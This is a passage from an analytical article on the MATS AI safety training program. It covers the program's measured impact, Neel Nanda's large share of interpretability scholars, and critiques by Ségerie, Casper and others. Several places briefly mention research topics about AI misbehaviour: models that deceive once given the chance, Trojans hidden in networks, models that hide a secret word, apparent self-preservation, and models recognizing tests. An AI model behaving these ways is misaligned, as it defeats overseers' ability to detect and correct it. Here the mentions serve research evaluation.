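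Arb Research's study of AI Safety Camp comes closest to measuring what would have happened without a program, but it compared participants with their own earlier careers instead of with rejected applicants. Holton had expected to find almost nobody whose path the camp had really changed, but found several clear cases. Arb looked for similar estimates for MATS and found none.

According to Kidd, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has carried out several detailed evaluations of MATS but never released them. It has published some results from a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on major global risks or seemed likely to. When asked for the four most important influences on their careers, 60% named at least one program or organization that Coefficient Giving had funded. Six people (2%) named MATS, while 82 named a university group.

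The survey results provide little evidence about MATS's interpretability streams, because the answers mostly reflect 2020 to 2022, before the first stream began. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a member of the team that ran the survey, also acknowledges that some respondents came through the funded organizations and that knowing who was asking may have influenced their answers. The survey targeted people already in the field or close to it, so it provides little information about people who had the same influences but went elsewhere.

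In 2026 Kidd said MATS was working on a new impact analysis. MATS made its admission decisions for the winter 2024-25 cohort and all earlier ones more than 18 months ago, so it could already compare applicants just above its admission cutoff with those just below it.

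## Did the programs steer too many newcomers toward one mentor's agenda?

The programs may have sent too many newcomers into interpretability, taught too many of them one mentor's approach to it (in practice, Nanda's), or prepared people for jobs at large AI companies when other employers needed them more. Critics have argued at length about the focus on interpretability and the jobs at large companies. Nobody seems to have published the complaint about a single mentor explicitly, but Nanda's stream was large enough to make it worth checking.

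### How much of MATS was interpretability?

In summer 2023, about a fifth of the final projects at MATS involved mechanistic interpretability, and a third involved evaluations or demonstrations of what models can do. The share for interpretability as a whole was somewhat higher than a fifth, because MATS lists activation engineering, the kind of steering research that Turner supervised, as a separate area.

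One reader of that summer's results thought even a fifth was too much and would have cut both shares by half or more. The reader suspected that scholars preferred projects with quick, visible results to more speculative and neglected ones. Rocket and colleagues said that MATS deliberately favored research that often "touches reality" and supported speculative work mainly as a hedge. They added that funders' preferences partly determined which mentors MATS could support.

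The share then rose sharply. In *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues found that 52% of the next cohort's talks were about interpretability and 37% were about mechanistic interpretability. Interpretability filled the first day of a two-day symposium.

MATS had about 60 scholars at a time when it estimated that technical AI safety had about 500 researchers. Its organizers worried that backing too many mentors with one style of research could "unintentionally steer" the field's composition. The effect could be much larger in mechanistic interpretability, which Nanda had estimated in 2023 had only 30 to 50 people. If 37% of the 63 winter scholars worked on it, that was 23 people.

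### What share was Nanda's?

Nanda had ten of the 63 scholars that winter, or 16%. MATS doesn't report his share of the mechanistic interpretability work, but the talks allow a rough estimate:

Nanda's share = his scholars / (mechanistic interpretability's share of talks × all scholars)

This gives 10 / (0.37 × 63), or 43%, assuming that all ten worked on mechanistic interpretability and that a talk represented the same number of scholars in every stream. The second assumption is doubtful because Nanda's scholars usually work in pairs. If each pair gave one talk and everyone else spoke alone, there were 58 talks, about 21 of them on mechanistic interpretability. Nanda's ten scholars would have given five of those talks and 16 other people would have given the rest, so his share would be 38% of the mechanistic interpretability scholars but 24% of the talks.

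The same method gives a higher figure for summer 2023, when Nanda had nine scholars. A fifth of 60 scholars is 12, so his share would be 75%. If his scholars formed four teams and everyone else worked alone, it would be about 56%.

MATS reports 18 interpretability scholars in its winter 2024-25 cohort. The number Nanda mentored isn't public, but he averaged about eight per cohort in this period, which would be about 44% of the 18.

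| Cohort | Nanda's scholars | Share of the cohort | Share of mechanistic interpretability | Share of all interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 9 | 15% | 56% to 75% | unknown |
| Winter 2023-24 | 10 | 16% | 38% to 43% | 28% to 36% |
| Winter 2024-25 | about 8 | about 10% | unknown | about 44% |

The last two columns are estimates, and adding or removing a few scholars would change them noticeably. Still, Nanda clearly accounted for a much larger share of the subject than any other MATS mentor. In summer 2023 he probably supervised most of the program's mechanistic interpretability scholars, since Sharkey was apparently the only other mentor who specialized in it.

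Addressing the complaint about too much interpretability can also worsen the complaint about one mentor. Interpretability grew in winter 2023-24 as MATS added five new mentors in the subject, which made the program less dependent on Nanda. When MATS later cut the subject back, his share of what remained probably rose.

### Influence outside the stream

Counting scholars leaves out people who learned from Nanda without joining his research phase. In winter 2023-24, fewer than a quarter of the people who entered his training phase, including auditors, went on to the research phase. The training group read four papers together, three of them by the Anthropic team where Nanda had started out.

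Many more people learned from Nanda's free material. Wiblin credits his early blog posts with helping to start the field and reports that one of his three-hour videos had 30,000 views. ARENA teaches with Nanda's library, TransformerLens. When MATS asked scholars to rate their technical skill, its example for mechanistic interpretability was how well they could use "TransformerLens and other tools". Someone could learn from the videos, practice with the library, pick a question from the list of 200 open problems and then join Sharkey's stream, and MATS would count them as Sharkey's scholar.

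Nanda's former scholars extend his influence further, since some of them, including Conmy and Bloom, have gone on to mentor newcomers themselves.

The programs' influence on newcomers' research agendas can't be quantified. Tools make some questions easier to study than others, though using someone's software doesn't mean adopting their research goals. TransformerLens made it easy to patch every attention head in GPT-2 small, and many beginners' projects did something similar.

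### Ségerie's case against interpretability

The most detailed criticism was Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). A theory of impact explains how a line of research would do good. Ségerie started by criticizing a list of 20 such theories that Nanda had written, and Nanda was among those who gave feedback on the result.

Nanda's list included checking a model for deception by examining its features and circuits. Ségerie, drawing on Hubinger, objected that a model might have no plan to deceive anyone until it had an opportunity. Similarly, examining a factory's cleaning robot wouldn't reveal a plan for what to do in a jungle, because the robot has none.

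A more ambitious idea was to list all of a model's features and look for dangerous ones. Ségerie argued that a feature isn't dangerous in itself. A feature that responds to pictures of guns could belong to a harmful system or to one that only recognizes weapons. The dangerous properties are broad abilities such as hacking, which depend on many features working together.

Ségerie also doubted that interpretability helps predict what future models will do. For example, researchers measured models' performance during training and noticed that the models suddenly learned to copy repeated text. Research on induction heads explained this improvement afterward.

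Ségerie thought something simpler than interpretability would work better for most purposes. If a dangerous plan requires a model to reason in writing, people can monitor the writing. Ségerie also warned that interpretability could do harm by giving developers a false sense of control or helping them build more capable models.

Ségerie wrote in the post that 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA in June 2023 were on interpretability. Students at the last three ML4Good bootcamps had also started out interested in it, and Apart Research's interpretability hackathons drew about three times as many people as its other hackathons. Ségerie called the subject a "honeypot" that attracts technical people to AI safety, and argued that most of them would then do more good in another area. MATS's interpretability streams were also among its most competitive, so many applicants tried hard, were turned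 away and lost motivation. Ségerie admitted sending too many students into the subject.

These figures show what beginners liked, and a bootcamp project lasts only about a week. An ARENA organizer who had since joined Nanda's stream, evidently McDougall, made this point in the comments on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. The projects were meant to teach engineering and teamwork, and ARENA hadn't even required them to concern safety. But the organizer also said that many participants chose interpretability because they had spent so much time around people who worked on it, which supports Ségerie's concern.

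Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, strongly disagreed with the main argument. He thought it was a mistake to demand a clear use for interpretability in advance, because nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before understanding it. But although he considered interpretability the best route to a principled understanding of neural networks, he agreed that newcomers were probably giving it too much weight, judging by Ségerie's numbers.

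Ségerie later became more optimistic, mainly because of sparse autoencoders and methods that read or edit a model's representations directly, but still thought the field had its priorities wrong. The wider argument has continued in *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, which calls Ségerie's post well argued but rejects its conclusion, and in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, which questions the whole effort to trace a model's reasoning through neurons and circuits.

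### Casper and the closed community

Stephen Casper objected more to how AI safety researchers studied superposition than to the topic itself. Posting as scasper, Casper wrote that their work had created "generational confusion and insularity that are harmful".

Superposition, in which several features share the same neurons, closely resembles a problem that other machine learning researchers had studied under the name disentanglement. They wanted each internal unit of a network to represent one property. Casper argued that AI safety researchers had renamed the problem and then repeated some of the work. A newcomer who searched only for "superposition" could miss years of relevant papers.

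Casper also thought that much of the research relied on toy tasks, hand-picked examples and a lot of human effort, so it gave little evidence about whether the methods would work on real systems. Researchers should judge an interpretability tool by the same standard as any other tool. If testing a model on unusual inputs finds a fault faster than studying its circuits does, the circuit study deserves no extra credit for being harder. In an interview with Filan (2023), Casper said the field should combine engineering with basic science. They also discussed a benchmark, which Casper had helped develop, that tests whether interpretability tools can find Trojans (harmful behaviors that someone has hidden in a network).

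None of this was aimed at Nanda personally. But a large stream with a fixed reading list can pass a community's blind spots on to newcomers, and Nanda's four papers all came from the tradition Casper was criticizing. More mentors would help only if they had read different things. Casper became one of them at MATS the following winter, and called it one of the "most fruitful and enjoyable" collaborations of their career.

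### Preparation for jobs at large labs

The argument about companies took place mostly in the comments on the winter retrospective. Before a career fair, 23 scholars had said which organizations they most wanted to meet, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI ranked highest. A reader named Akash, who worked on AI policy, doubted that most scholars would do the most good there and suggested the British and American government institutes that test AI, the independent evaluator METR, or new organizations.

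Kidd replied that the scholars wanted to continue their research, and for many of them the leading teams were at those companies. By Kidd's count, 44% of that winter's research was on interpretability and 17% on oversight and control, compared with 18% on evaluations and demonstrations. New organizations also had trouble raising money.

Akash answered that MATS had chosen the mentors and the scholars, so it was partly responsible for what the scholars wanted. The ERA fellowship had decided to give two thirds of its places to governance, which showed that a program could choose differently. Akash also asked whether the best use of MATS was "serving as an upskilling program for the scaling labs", since those labs could already attract and pay talented people.

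This is a good objection to treating scholars' preferences as fixed. Kidd's best reply was that MATS had tried to broaden the program but struggled to find mentors. In summer 2023 it approached seven people in governance and strategy, and only one was interested. For the 2024 cohorts it approached 25, and seven said they were interested. The summer 2024 list included four governance mentors.

Nanda, who pointed out his own bias as a Google DeepMind employee, thought the scholars' preferences were reasonable. He argued that whichever company builds very powerful AI will need a good safety team, that some research requires access to the newest models, and that beginners can learn engineering from the people at AI companies. He was also skeptical of inexperienced researchers founding organizations.

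Another worry was about scholars' motives. MATS had asked mentors to rate, out of 10, how strongly each scholar was motivated by making AI go well, as opposed to motives such as money or prestige. The median rating was 8, and 85% of scholars were rated at least 6. Of those rated 5 or lower, 63% had a mentor at one of the large companies, compared with 27% of the others. Based on these figures, about a third of all the scholars had such a mentor.

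Kidd suggested that company mentors might be stricter judges, or that their scholars might really be less committed, or both. A critic in the discussion found the second explanation much more likely, and argued that people who had chosen to work at these companies were poorly placed to judge whether others should. The ratings can't show which explanation is right, because each mentor rated different scholars.

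Few scholars got these jobs in 2024, so MATS seems to have raised more hopes than it fulfilled. The complaint may be stronger now, because MATS tells applicants in its description of the 2026 megastream that people in it often go on to long-term positions at places such as Anthropic, Redwood Research and OpenAI.

### Did newcomers have other choices?

The simplest defense of the programs is that scholars chose Nanda themselves. They applied to him by name and did ten hours of unpaid work for a chance at a place. Interpretability was also the most popular subject among 1,331 summer 2024 and other recent applicants to MATS, according to Kidd. A program that ignored this interest would have turned away many strong people.

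But an applicant's interests depend on what they have already seen. In 2023 a beginner could find hours of free teaching on mechanistic interpretability but very little on safety evaluations, for which ARENA later had to write its own course. In the discussion of Ségerie's post, one defender of interpretability thought so many people worked on it mainly because they saw no promising alternative. The defender proposed that critics explain clearly why other subjects were worth working on.

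Another defense, that MATS had few mentors to choose from, holds for summer 2023, when it turned down only about two prospective mentors, but no longer held by winter 2024-25, when 87 people applied to mentor.

Scholars who wanted to study interpretability with someone other than Nanda had options. In winter 2023-24, Sharkey and the five new interpretability mentors had their own agendas, although most of their streams were small. Nanda had so many good candidates because of the applicants' own choices, but MATS decided how many places each mentor got. It gave Nanda ten, while many other mentors got fewer than they wanted.

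### How MATS rebalanced

MATS accepted part of the criticism. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues called mechanistic interpretability "relatively over-represented" in the winter cohort and planned to reduce its share in favor of evaluations, oversight and control. They also announced an advisory board to help choose mentors.

The table shows what happened next. The winter 2023-24 figures and the summer 2024 plan come from Kidd, and the last row comes from MATS's account of how it selected mentors.

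| Cohort | Interpretability | Oversight and control | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023-24 | 44% | 17% | 18% |
| Summer 2024 (planned) | 35% | 27% | 17% |
| Winter 2024-25 | 23% | 31% | 22% |

The number of interpretability scholars fell from about 28 to 18 in a year, even though the cohort grew from 63 to 77. Interpretability went from by far the largest subject to the second largest.

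The real decline may be a little smaller. In winter 2024-25, MATS classified scholars by their mentor's main subject and put "shard theory" under a separate heading for research on agents. Turner's study of the maze-solving network came out of shard theory, so some scholars who examined models' internals were probably counted under that heading.

The change came from MATS selecting mentors differently, since plenty of interpretability researchers still applied. It accepted seven of those 24 applicants (29%), compared with half of the applicants in other subjects. Six of the 12 advisors worked on interpretability themselves, five of them on mechanistic interpretability, so the lower rate wasn't due to a dislike of the field.

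The board made MATS less dependent on Nanda in one way but more dependent in another, because he was one of the advisors. MATS ignored advisors' ratings of themselves, but advisors could rate other people in their field, and most focused on the areas they knew. The median applicant had four reviewers, so a single advisor could supply a quarter of the ratings for a possible rival. MATS said it accepted some lower-rated mentors partly to counter the advisors' biases. It originally kept the advisors' names private so they could be candid. After a reader objected that general descriptions of the board gave outsiders almost nothing to check, MATS named the ten advisors who agreed to be named.

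Comparable figures for later cohorts don't seem to be public. For summer 2026, MATS asked applicants to choose among five tracks: empirical research, policy and strategy, technical governance, theory, and compute infrastructure. Interpretability no longer has its own track, so its share is harder for outsiders to measure. Nanda planned to take about eight of the 120 scholars that summer, or 7%. This is less than half his share in 2023, mostly because the program has doubled in size while his stream hasn't shrunk much.

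### When Nanda changed direction

Nanda's change of mind gives some idea of how much his scholars depended on his judgment. In early 2023, he told AXRP that the field's core goal was to get really good at understanding what a finished network does and why, even if that took a lot of time. From about mid-2024, he moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. By July 2025, according to Wiblin, he saw mechanistic interpretability as one useful tool among many. He had gone from expecting a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to expecting a "high chance of medium big deal".

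Nanda also told Wiblin that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective. MATS's *Neel Nanda* now describes his stream as including work that reads and carefully edits a model's written reasoning without looking inside the model. Suggested topics include detecting deception, finding out why a model did something that looked alarming, and keeping models from recognizing tests.

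His scholars' projects changed too. The table covers only those discussed in earlier sections, about a third of the papers he has supervised.

| Year | Subjects of projects Nanda supervised or co-wrote |
|---|---|
| 2023 | the algorithm in small networks that combine group elements; one attention head in GPT-2 small; the sentiment direction; misleading patches |
| 2024 | sparse autoencoders for attention layers; transcoders; how models recognize names they know; BatchTopK |
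| 2025 | whether sparse autoencoders find basic features; Matryoshka autoencoders; models that hide a secret word; models that seem to protect themselves |

Projects shifted from individual circuits to sparse autoencoders around the beginning of 2024, and then toward odd or worrying behavior in larger models during 2025. The second shift came later than Nanda's own. Papers on autoencoders kept coming out for months after mid-2024, as expected when a paper takes half a year or more to finish.

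The scholars seem to have followed their mentor. Nanda took 16 to 20 people a year, so that many newcomers could spend their first research experience on a method that later disappoints. They were also unlikely to resist, since Nanda advises beginners to borrow ideas from a mentor and admits to favoring applicants who share his interests.

But others shared Nanda's enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders. Sharkey had worked on them earlier, Anthropic and Google DeepMind invested heavily in them, and even Ségerie became more hopeful because of them. A scholar who avoided Nanda's stream in 2024 could easily have ended up working on the same method. If that was a mistake, most of the field made it, and spreading the same scholars among more interpretability mentors wouldn't have prevented it. Casper's complaint about a closed community fits these events better than a complaint about one mentor.

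The scholars also helped to correct the mistake. Leask, Bussmann and their colleagues showed that sparse autoencoders don't provide a complete list of basic features. Makelov and Lange, working from an idea of Nanda's, had already shown how a popular kind of experiment could mislead researchers. Nanda co-authored both papers. People who depended completely on a mentor's favorite methods would have struggled to publish such results.

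Nanda's new position is also closer to his critics'. Ségerie had argued that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. The project on apparent self-preservation, in which changing the prompts was enough, supports this. Casper had called for comparing every method with a simple alternative.

Some researchers think this correction has gone too far. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticizes the idea that the field should measure progress by results on practical safety tasks. Understanding a model takes extra work, and this standard compares the results with those of methods that skip that work. Suppose a scholar discovers how a model represents a lie, but a simple probe detects lies equally well. By this standard the discovery adds nothing, so the scholar may abandon it, even if it would have led to something better a few years later.

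If that criticism is right, it matters that some other mentors still teach the more ambitious approach, including researchers at the Alignment Research Center and Timaeus. A newcomer who disagrees with Nanda's present view therefore has other mentors to turn to, though neither organization has nearly as much material for beginners as he does.

Learning one mentor's methods hasn't kept scholars committed to those methods for long, at least among those whose careers are public. Rushing, for example, soon moved from circuits research to AI control.
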